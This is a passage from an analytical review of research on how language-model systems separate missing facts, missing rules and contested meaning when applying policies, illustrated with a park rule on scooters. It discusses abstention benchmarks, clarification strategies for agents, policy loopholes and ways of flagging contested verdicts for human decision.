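Part of the drop may come from the clarifications, because Hou and colleagues showed GPT-4 the sixteen most similar questions as examples before it wrote each set. Part may be chance, since they and Walha and colleagues each tested 200 AmbigQA questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 0.08. The gains on AmbigInst are too large to be chance. They are also more relevant to rules, because an unclear policy is more like an ambiguous instruction than an ambiguous trivia question. But the ambiguities in AmbigInst are deliberately obvious, and few by-laws have ambiguities that are so easy to spot.

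The main experiments in all three papers test how well a method finds ambiguity, and two of them also test whether total uncertainty predicts mistakes. None of these experiments separately tests the uncertainty that remains after clarification. So there is some evidence that the uncertainty clarifications remove is ambiguity, but much less evidence that the rest is the model's ignorance.

### Underspecification as a category of its own

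The methods above divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, and they classify ambiguity as aleatoric. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that, for chatbots, ambiguity is strictly neither. They propose a separate category, underspecification, for uncertainty that arises because a user hasn't provided all the information or hasn't made the task clear.

Their argument depends on what would remove the uncertainty. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question has more than one possible answer. More training can't help, because even a model that knew the answer to every question wouldn't know which country the user meant. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric by the usual definition, yet the user can remove it by naming the country. AmbigQA found similar ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of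 real Google queries.

Kirchhof and colleagues distinguish missing context, as with the film, from an unclear task. Older systems did one job, such as sorting photographs, but a chatbot has to infer its job from the conversation. Its probability for an answer y to an input x is an average over the tasks t the user may have in mind:

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) · P(t | x)

A warden who pastes the park rule and a report into a chat window without asking a question may want a verdict, a draft of the fine or a polite letter to the rider. The facts, definitions and readings in the scooter example would not show which of these the warden wants.

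They concede that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful in training, for example when researchers choose which data to label next. Their evidence that chatbots handle underspecification badly is dated. The best model in the study they cite was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which spotted ambiguous questions 57% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

I find the case for making missing context a separate category convincing for missing facts. The category also covers an unknown rule when the by-laws exist but whoever set up the model left them out. It is less helpful for contested meaning. Kirchhof and colleagues count vague wording as missing context, but the warden who pastes in the park rule didn't write it. Asking the warden can settle whether there is a motor, but not what "vehicle" means.

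### Noticing that the governing rule is absent

Somebody has to notice that the by-laws are missing before anyone can supply them. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models notice this kind of gap in case law, using CaseHOLD, a collection of 5,314 test passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the holding, the statement of what that case decided, is blanked out. The model has to choose the right holding from five.

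Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is the one the court meant. In 1,670 randomly chosen passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. He compared six ordinary language models with four "System One" decision models, a type that appeared in September 2026. These are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

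When the correct holding was missing, the ordinary models chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of passages. Jev, the most cautious decision model, chose a wrong one in 30%. In one passage, about a remedy that a court would not introduce in hindsight, all six ordinary models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models answered "none".

A model could decline to pick a holding at random, without noticing that the right one is missing. The table compares the two rates. I calculated the last column from Demir's figures, and it depends on the correct holding being absent in 31% of passages.

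| Model | "None" when the holding was missing | "None" when it was there | Share of "none" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 69.9% | 26.2% | 55% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 59.0% | 9.5% | 74% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 43.5% | 1.8% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.2% | 4.2% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9% | 2.8% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.4% | 2.1% | 76% |
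| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 78.2% | 58.1% | 38% |

The small Qwen model declined most often when the holding was missing, but it also declined most of the time when the holding was there, so its declining carries little information. The same is partly true of Jev's caution. Gemini noticed somewhat fewer missing holdings than Jev but rarely declined when the holding was there. For the decision models, the probability of "none" is a usable signal. It ranked passages without a correct holding above passages with one between 73% and 89% of the time.

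This is the most direct evidence on the unknown rule, but it probably overstates how well models notice when they lack a rule. The sixth option tells them that the answer may be missing, while a one-line park rule whose definitions are a few pages further on carries no such warning. The models also knew much of the case law already. Given only a case's citation, the strongest picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by guessing. A model that remembers a holding can see that it isn't on the list, but it has no memory of a small park's by-laws. However, Demir reports that hiding the names and citations lowered the models' accuracy by no more than 5.7 points, so they did not depend on recognising the case.

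In other respects the test may be unfair to the ordinary models, because they ran on their lowest reasoning setting with a single prompt and the replacement holdings resembled the originals. The test also covers only one way authority can be missing. Demir mentions cases that a later court has overruled or that come from the wrong jurisdiction, and a model could be given such a case and fail to detect the problem.

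### Where facts, context and law run together

The scooter example depends on being able to tell a fact from a rule, and a rule from an interpretation of that rule. These distinctions are harder to make when people explain why judges disagree.

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* sorts the reasons for divided votes at the European Court of Human Rights. Some reasons lie in the case. The legal sources may support more than one outcome (normative uncertainty), the file may be long and inconsistently written (narrative complexity), or the case may involve social and political circumstances that the law doesn't clearly address (specific legal context). Others lie in the judges, whose legal training and values differ, or in changes over time in a judge's views or the case law.

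Normative uncertainty is close to contested meaning, and a change in the case law is an unknown rule for anyone who hasn't heard of it. The study mentions missing facts as "factual uncertainty" but leaves them out because the court does not reason about evidence. Context has no counterpart in the scooter example.

With the help of a legal expert, the researchers chose a measurable stand-in for several of these reasons and checked whether votes were more divided where it was present:

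| Stand-in | What it stands for | Average vote entropy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court marks the judgment as a key case | Normative uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| The accused state ranks high on a democracy index | Specific legal context | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The applicant is vulnerable | Specific legal context | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Seventeen judges sit instead of seven | Differences between judges | 0.50 | 0.49 |

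For comparison, a six-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.41 and a five-to-two vote 0.60. The study concludes that disagreement is associated more with context than with normative uncertainty, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference for highly ranked states is statistically solid but tiny. The difference for vulnerable applicants is larger, but the reported t-value of −1.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 in the study's table, so this difference may be due to chance. Key cases are also a doubtful sign of unsettled law, because the court picks them afterwards.

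Even a firm result for vulnerable applicants would be hard to classify. The human-rights convention doesn't define vulnerability, and the judges don't explain how they recognise it. If they divide more often over vulnerable applicants, the reason could be the social circumstances or legal uncertainty about what "vulnerable" means. The study acknowledges that its categories overlap here, since judges' own values also affect whom they regard as vulnerable.

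A test that supplies one missing thing at a time can make a contested meaning look like a missing fact. Telling a panel that the applicant was seventeen and in custody supplies facts. Telling them that the applicant was vulnerable seems to do the same, but it gives them part of the verdict. In the park, "the scooter has a motor" is a fact and "the scooter is a vehicle" is a conclusion, while "the scooter is dangerous" could pass for either. If the warden adds a line like the last one, the doubt will fall, and the drop will be counted as the effect of a missing fact, when the warden had settled a contested meaning on his own.

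Describing facts and applying the law are easily confused in French judgments. In Floro and colleagues' study of hidden citations, a third expert settled disputes between the first two and gave reasons. In 43.4% of the 339 disputes, the reason was that the passage only described facts or a party's claims, without any reasoning by the court, although one of the first two experts had read the same passage as applying the law.

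Floro and colleagues explain this with Hart's core and penumbra. In a clear case, a court can simply state that the rule applies. In a borderline case, it has to go through the facts in detail before deciding, and the sentence stating the decision then reads like a finding of fact. Fact and law are therefore hardest to tell apart where a rule is most open to dispute. They cite an earlier study of US court opinions that also found low agreement on which sentences were factual and which were legal.

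Their example is Article 1219, which lets one party to a contract withhold performance if the other side's failure to perform is "sufficiently serious". A business claimed it had been without electricity. The court wrote that nobody had established a *permanent* loss of power, so withholding performance entirely was not justified. One expert read this as a finding about the electricity supply. The other two read it as a ruling on how serious a failure must be. The court's sentence fits both readings.

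The experts could consult the whole judgment, so the 43.4% is not the share of disputes caused by a missing fact. The figure also rests on one person's classification, and the question was what a court had done, not whether a rule covers a case. Still, it suggests that labels such as "missing fact" and "contested meaning" may themselves be open to dispute, most often in borderline cases.

The dispute over the copy of a credit offer raises a similar difficulty with the unknown rule. One expert thought the court had applied Article 1361 of the Civil Code. If that expert had overlooked the separate rules on consumer credit, the problem was an unknown rule, and mentioning those rules would have ended the disagreement. If the expert knew them and still thought the court was relying on the Civil Code, the disagreement was about meaning. The recorded labels are the same either way, and only a second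 round of verdicts, after someone had mentioned the consumer rules, could have distinguished the two cases.

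## Whether separate signals change what a system should do

Finding out whether a model lacks a fact, lacks a rule or faces a contested meaning takes extra queries or verdicts, and people can still dispute the answer. The work is worth doing only if the answer changes what the system does next.

### A remedy for each source of doubt

If the report doesn't mention whether the scooter has a motor, the system should ask the warden. If the by-laws might define "vehicle", it should look them up. If all the facts about the slow scooter are known and there is no definition, it should refer the case to whoever has authority over the rule, which here is the park committee. If the model wavers over a van on the lawn even though it has the whole file, the organisation needs to fix the prompt, retrain the model or use a different one, rather than investigate the van.

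The wrong remedy can do harm as well as waste effort. If the system asks the warden whether "vehicle" covers slow electric scooters, he may well answer, and so settle a question that the committee should decide. A search for a definition that doesn't exist may turn up another park's by-laws, and the model may apply them. Sending the van's case to the committee produces the right verdict but doesn't correct the model, so the same problem can arise with the next van.

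Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, tested whether it helps to match the response to the kind of uncertainty. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated tasks in which a language model handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. If a customer wants a "later" flight, only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the airline's system. Before each action, the model proposes five interpretations of what the customer wants and up to four next actions under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the system asks the customer. If they don't, but the right action is still uncertain, it checks the records or the company's policy. Otherwise it acts.

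| What the system adds to the ordinary agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Questions to the customer only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Checks of records and policy only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Whichever fits the doubt | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The gain over the ordinary agent is large, but the gain over always asking the customer is three points on 165 tasks, each run three times, and could be due to chance. On the airline tasks alone, checking records did as well as choosing between checking records and asking the customer.

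The method has no remedy for a contested rule. Li and colleagues sorted about 19,000 moments of uncertainty into nine kinds, none of which covers a policy that supports two readings. Doubt about what the policy means would remain whatever the customer wanted, so the system would treat it as something to look up.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) studies human interpreters and comes closer to contested meaning. Crowd workers rated how similar pairs of words were and how toxic online comments were, giving a range instead of a single score. A wide range meant the worker was unsure, and ranges that did not overlap meant workers disagreed. One remedy was to provide context, such as the comment that a toxic reply was answering. The other was deliberation, where small groups discussed their disagreements and wrote new guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered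 toxic."

Context narrowed the ranges on the items where workers had been least sure, by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed items by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments. Each of these groups had only about five items, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average when new people rate the same items. But that would have lowered scores under the mismatched remedy too, and that remedy produced no significant drop. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each item the remedy it seemed to need, both kinds of uncertainty fell on average, but the drops were not statistically significant.

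A fault in the model and a fault in the rule can both look like a wrong answer, so it is easy to repair the wrong one. *PolicyBank* (2026) separates an agent's reasoning errors from "specification gaps", where the written policy lags behind what the organisation requires. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found similar gaps in a later version of τ-bench. One clause of the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and another lets every customer change cabin. The policy doesn't address whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, yet the benchmark accepts only one answer.

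GPT-5 completed 32% of its runs on the seven airline tasks with such gaps and 65% on the others. For two other models, the difference was about five percentage points. Someone who trusted the scores would try to improve GPT-5 instead of adding the missing sentence to the policy.

### One flag and a person who sorts

A simpler design has one flag, meaning "unsure", and a person who reads each flagged case and decides what it needs. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes something like this for content moderation. Models decide the easy cases, and for hard ones, which involve complex values, cultural context or ambiguous intent, they supply reasons to help a human expert. Ambiguous intent often means a fact is missing, while a clash of values is closer to contested meaning, so the expert has to work out which problem each case has.

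People may be quite good at this. A warden who reads "scooter ridden across the lawn" will notice at once that the report doesn't mention a motor. Chatbot users already choose among remedies, according to interviews in *U-Lens* (2026). Some search the web, some ask a follow-up question or try another model, and some hold off on judging.

Language models have been worse at it. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) took 650 questions from five existing collections and altered some of the questions and documents so that a model might fail for one of three reasons. A document was missing for 250 questions, another 250 were ambiguous, and 150 were too hard for the model. The best of six models named the right reason 55% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored about 38%.

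GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions, but only 19% of those with a missing document and 20% of those beyond its ability. In one example, the user asks about yoga classes in New York, but the supplied document is about classes in London. A model may then ask whether the user meant London, when it should look for a better document.

These models date from 2024, and a method designed for sorting can do better. Li and colleagues tested one on 240 airline decisions, using labels that GPT-5.5 produced and they checked and corrected by hand. The method's F1 score, averaged over the three options, was 0.74, against 0.54 when they simply asked the same model to choose. But they had to tune the method on another 240 labelled decisions, and a different model needed different settings.

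A sorter that is usually right can still be worse than no sorter. If the system refers every doubtful case to a person, that person can recognize the contested ones. A sorter that mistakes the slow scooter for a case where the model doesn't know the rule sends it to lookup instead. The model may then find an irrelevant definition and give a confident verdict, so the case is no longer flagged as doubtful.

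### A hundred doubtful cases with invented costs

How much these mistakes matter depends on the effort they waste and the harm they do. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 cases, of which 50 lack a fact, 30 lack a rule and 20 are contested. Asking for a fact carries a penalty of 1, a lookup 0.1 and a referral 10. A referral always settles all three kinds of case. Sending a contested case to lookup by mistake produces an unauthorised verdict, which adds a penalty of 50.

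| Design | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everything | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| Perfect sorting | 50 × 1 + 30 × 0.1 + 20 × 10 | 253 |
| Sorter sends 5 contested cases to lookup | 50 × 1 + 35 × 0.1 + 15 × 10 + 5 × 50 | about 454 |
| Sorter refers 20 cases that only lack a fact | 30 × 1 + 30 × 0.1 + 40 × 10 | 433 |
| A person sorts perfectly, at 2 per case | 100 × 2 + 253 | 453 |

Even with five contested cases misfiled, sorting costs less than half as much as referring everything. It loses that advantage when the harm per misfiled case reaches about 159, because the total harm from the five cases then equals the saving. The harm is probably well below that for a fine that the committee can refund, but it could be far above it for an eviction.

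The sorter's accuracy is a poor guide to the loss it causes. The sorter that refers 20 cases unnecessarily is right 80% of the time, but it causes less loss than the one that misfiles five contested cases and is right 95% of the time. A needless referral wastes 9.9 and a missed one does harm of 50, so the system should refer a case that looks like a lookup whenever the chance that it is contested exceeds about 20%.

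The person who sorts at 2 per case does about as well as the automatic sorter that makes five mistakes. A single flag and a competent human can therefore work about as well as separate signals, as long as reading a case takes much less effort than deciding it.

A single flag can also work without a sorter if the system tries the cheap remedies in turn and checks after each one whether the doubt is gone. Looking up the rules for all 100 cases costs 10 and settles 30. Asking for a missing fact in the other 70 costs 70 and settles 50. Sending the last 20 to the committee costs 200, for a total of 280, which is 27 more than with perfect sorting. This method resembles the test that supplies one missing thing at a time, and it depends on the model staying unsure about contested cases after it has read the by-laws. If five contested cases lose their flag at the lookup stage, the total rises to 475.

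These totals leave out another advantage of separate signals. If all 20 contested cases involve slow scooters, one committee ruling settles the question, and the other 19 need only a lookup. The total for perfect sorting is then about 65. The committee can do this only if somebody notices that the cases raise the same open question, which a general "unsure" label would hide.

### Contested cases that raise no flag

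All these designs begin with cases the model doubts. Suppose the same model also decided 900 cases with confidence, and ten of them were contested. At a harm of 50 each, those ten would add up to 500, about twice the total for perfect sorting. Models do give confident verdicts on contested cases, as the French and human-rights data showed, and those cases never reach a human or automatic sorter. Finding them requires a signal that doesn't depend on the model's doubt.

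One such signal comes from reading the rules. Cao checked whether each clause of the airline's and the shop's policies covers the situation, deals with the edge cases, combines clearly with the other clauses, and relies on something the policy never states. This check found 17 gaps before Cao had looked at any model's answers.

In one of them, the policy mentions compensation "after confirming the facts" and changing or cancelling the booking. Models consistently took this to mean that a customer who neither changes nor cancels gets nothing, but the benchmark's answer is based on the opposite reading. On one task, three models failed all twelve attempts. Because the models shared a reading, looking for disagreement among them would not have exposed the gap.

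Twelve of the 17 gaps rest on Cao's reading of the text alone, with some help from AI tools, and no panel of people has judged whether competent interpreters disagree about the clauses. But the method would flag the park rule, which uses the word "vehicle" without defining it. The organisation could then refer every report about a small motorised device, however confident the model is, until the committee rules.

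Another signal comes from testing the rule on difficult cases in advance. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask a panel of raters whether a policy permits each test case and whether it prohibits it. They combine each rater's two answers into a number between 0 and 1, then average these numbers to get x̄. The disagreement score for the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which is 0 when all raters say the policy permits the case or all say it prohibits it, 0.96 when they split six to four, and 1 when they split evenly. The score is also 1 if every rater thinks the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case. The average score over all the cases measures how ambiguous the policy is.

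A language model is given two versions of a policy and generates test cases meant to comply with one and violate the other. Given "no motorised conveyances" and "nothing that endangers people on foot", it might well generate a case about a slow scooter.

When language models also acted as the raters, the scores correlated substantially with those from human raters on university speech rules, the only field where Dong and colleagues compared the two. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was did not work for policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. But the simulated raters all ran on one model, so they may make the same mistakes.

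### Three types of answer

Nanda and colleagues would build the signal into the output. Their system for the law of the sea would give one of three types of answer:

- A *determinate answer*, when the provisions it has retrieved all support one conclusion. An example is the duty to give notice before collecting genetic material from international waters.
- A *presentation of competing obligations*, when treaties make different demands on the same actor. The system sets out both and marks the law as contested.
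- An *acknowledgement of incompleteness*, when it may have missed relevant provisions.

In the park example, these answers correspond roughly to a clear case, a contested meaning and an unknown rule. None of them corresponds to a missing fact.

The three types are based on a structured record of the law instead of the model's probabilities. Experts annotated each treaty provision with who holds a right or duty, what kind it is and whom it affects. If one actor has incompatible duties under two treaties, the conflict appears in the record however confident the model is. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) similarly uses formal rules, labelling a case "indecisive" if no rule applies and "contradictory" if the rules that apply give opposite answers.

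But the system can report a conflict only if it retrieves both conflicting provisions. If the best model in Nanda and colleagues' test found each provision independently at its overall rate of 53%, it would retrieve both 28% of the time and only one 50% of the time. With only one, the system would give a determinate answer to a contested question. The real risk may be higher, because the missed provisions were mainly ones where the treaties overlap.

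Nanda and colleagues suggest following cross-references and issuing a warning when a retrieved provision cites a missing one. They also suggest presenting every answer as possibly incomplete, but the same warning on every answer gives the user little information about any particular one. They illustrate the three types with one worked example and don't test how often a system would choose the right type.

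This system would also miss the slow scooter. The park has a single rule with one vague word, so there is no second provision that the rule could conflict with.

### Showing the contest when a verdict is due

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that a system should show that a question is contested even when it also has to give an answer. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would ordinarily argue about it. In 2023, for example, after a new law prohibited library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find them. The Bible has passages that might count, and a plain "yes" or "no" hides that it is a borderline case.

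Gur-Arieh and colleagues think choosing between interpretations is worse when a model does it than when an official does. One model can apply the same reading to an enormous number of questions, and people tend to treat its polished answer as final. A model's interpretation also usually lacks the named authors, stated reasons and route of appeal that a court's has.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object to treating disagreement between models as noise. They think *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* does this by rewording rules and prescribing one way of reading them. They argue that the choice between readings would remain even if every model agreed, and would be harder to see. Their objection seems strongest when engineers reword a rule to make a model more consistent, and weaker when the park committee rewrites its own rule, because the committee is then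 making a ruling.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, showing several interpretations side by side, with brief reasons. They also describe a moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to the policymakers if the verdict changes. This could catch some cases where the model is confident under any single wording, but not cases where its verdict is the same under every paraphrase. They illustrate the harms of ambiguity collapse but don't measure them, and they call for experiments on the remedies.

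One reply is that many rule systems need a single verdict. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes resolving ambiguity and filling gaps as a key function of judges. Legislators often write "reasonable" or "fair" so that someone can decide case by case. The warden has to fine the rider or let him go. If the system reports only that the rule is contested, the rider goes free, which has the same effect as a verdict of "no violation". Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that people need consistent consequences from inconsistent rules, but they want human legal actors to make the choice.

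The reply shows that somebody has to choose, but not that the choice should be presented in the same way as the verdict on the van. When the European Court of Human Rights splits four to three, it issues one binding judgment and publishes the vote. A park system could likewise return "no violation" for the slow scooter, add that the rule can be read another way, state the committee's provisional default reading, and tell the rider and the warden how to challenge it.

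Such a notice invites appeals, and people will stop reading it if it appears on too many verdicts. Using it also requires the committee to choose a default before the first case involving a slow scooter, or the model's own reading becomes the default.
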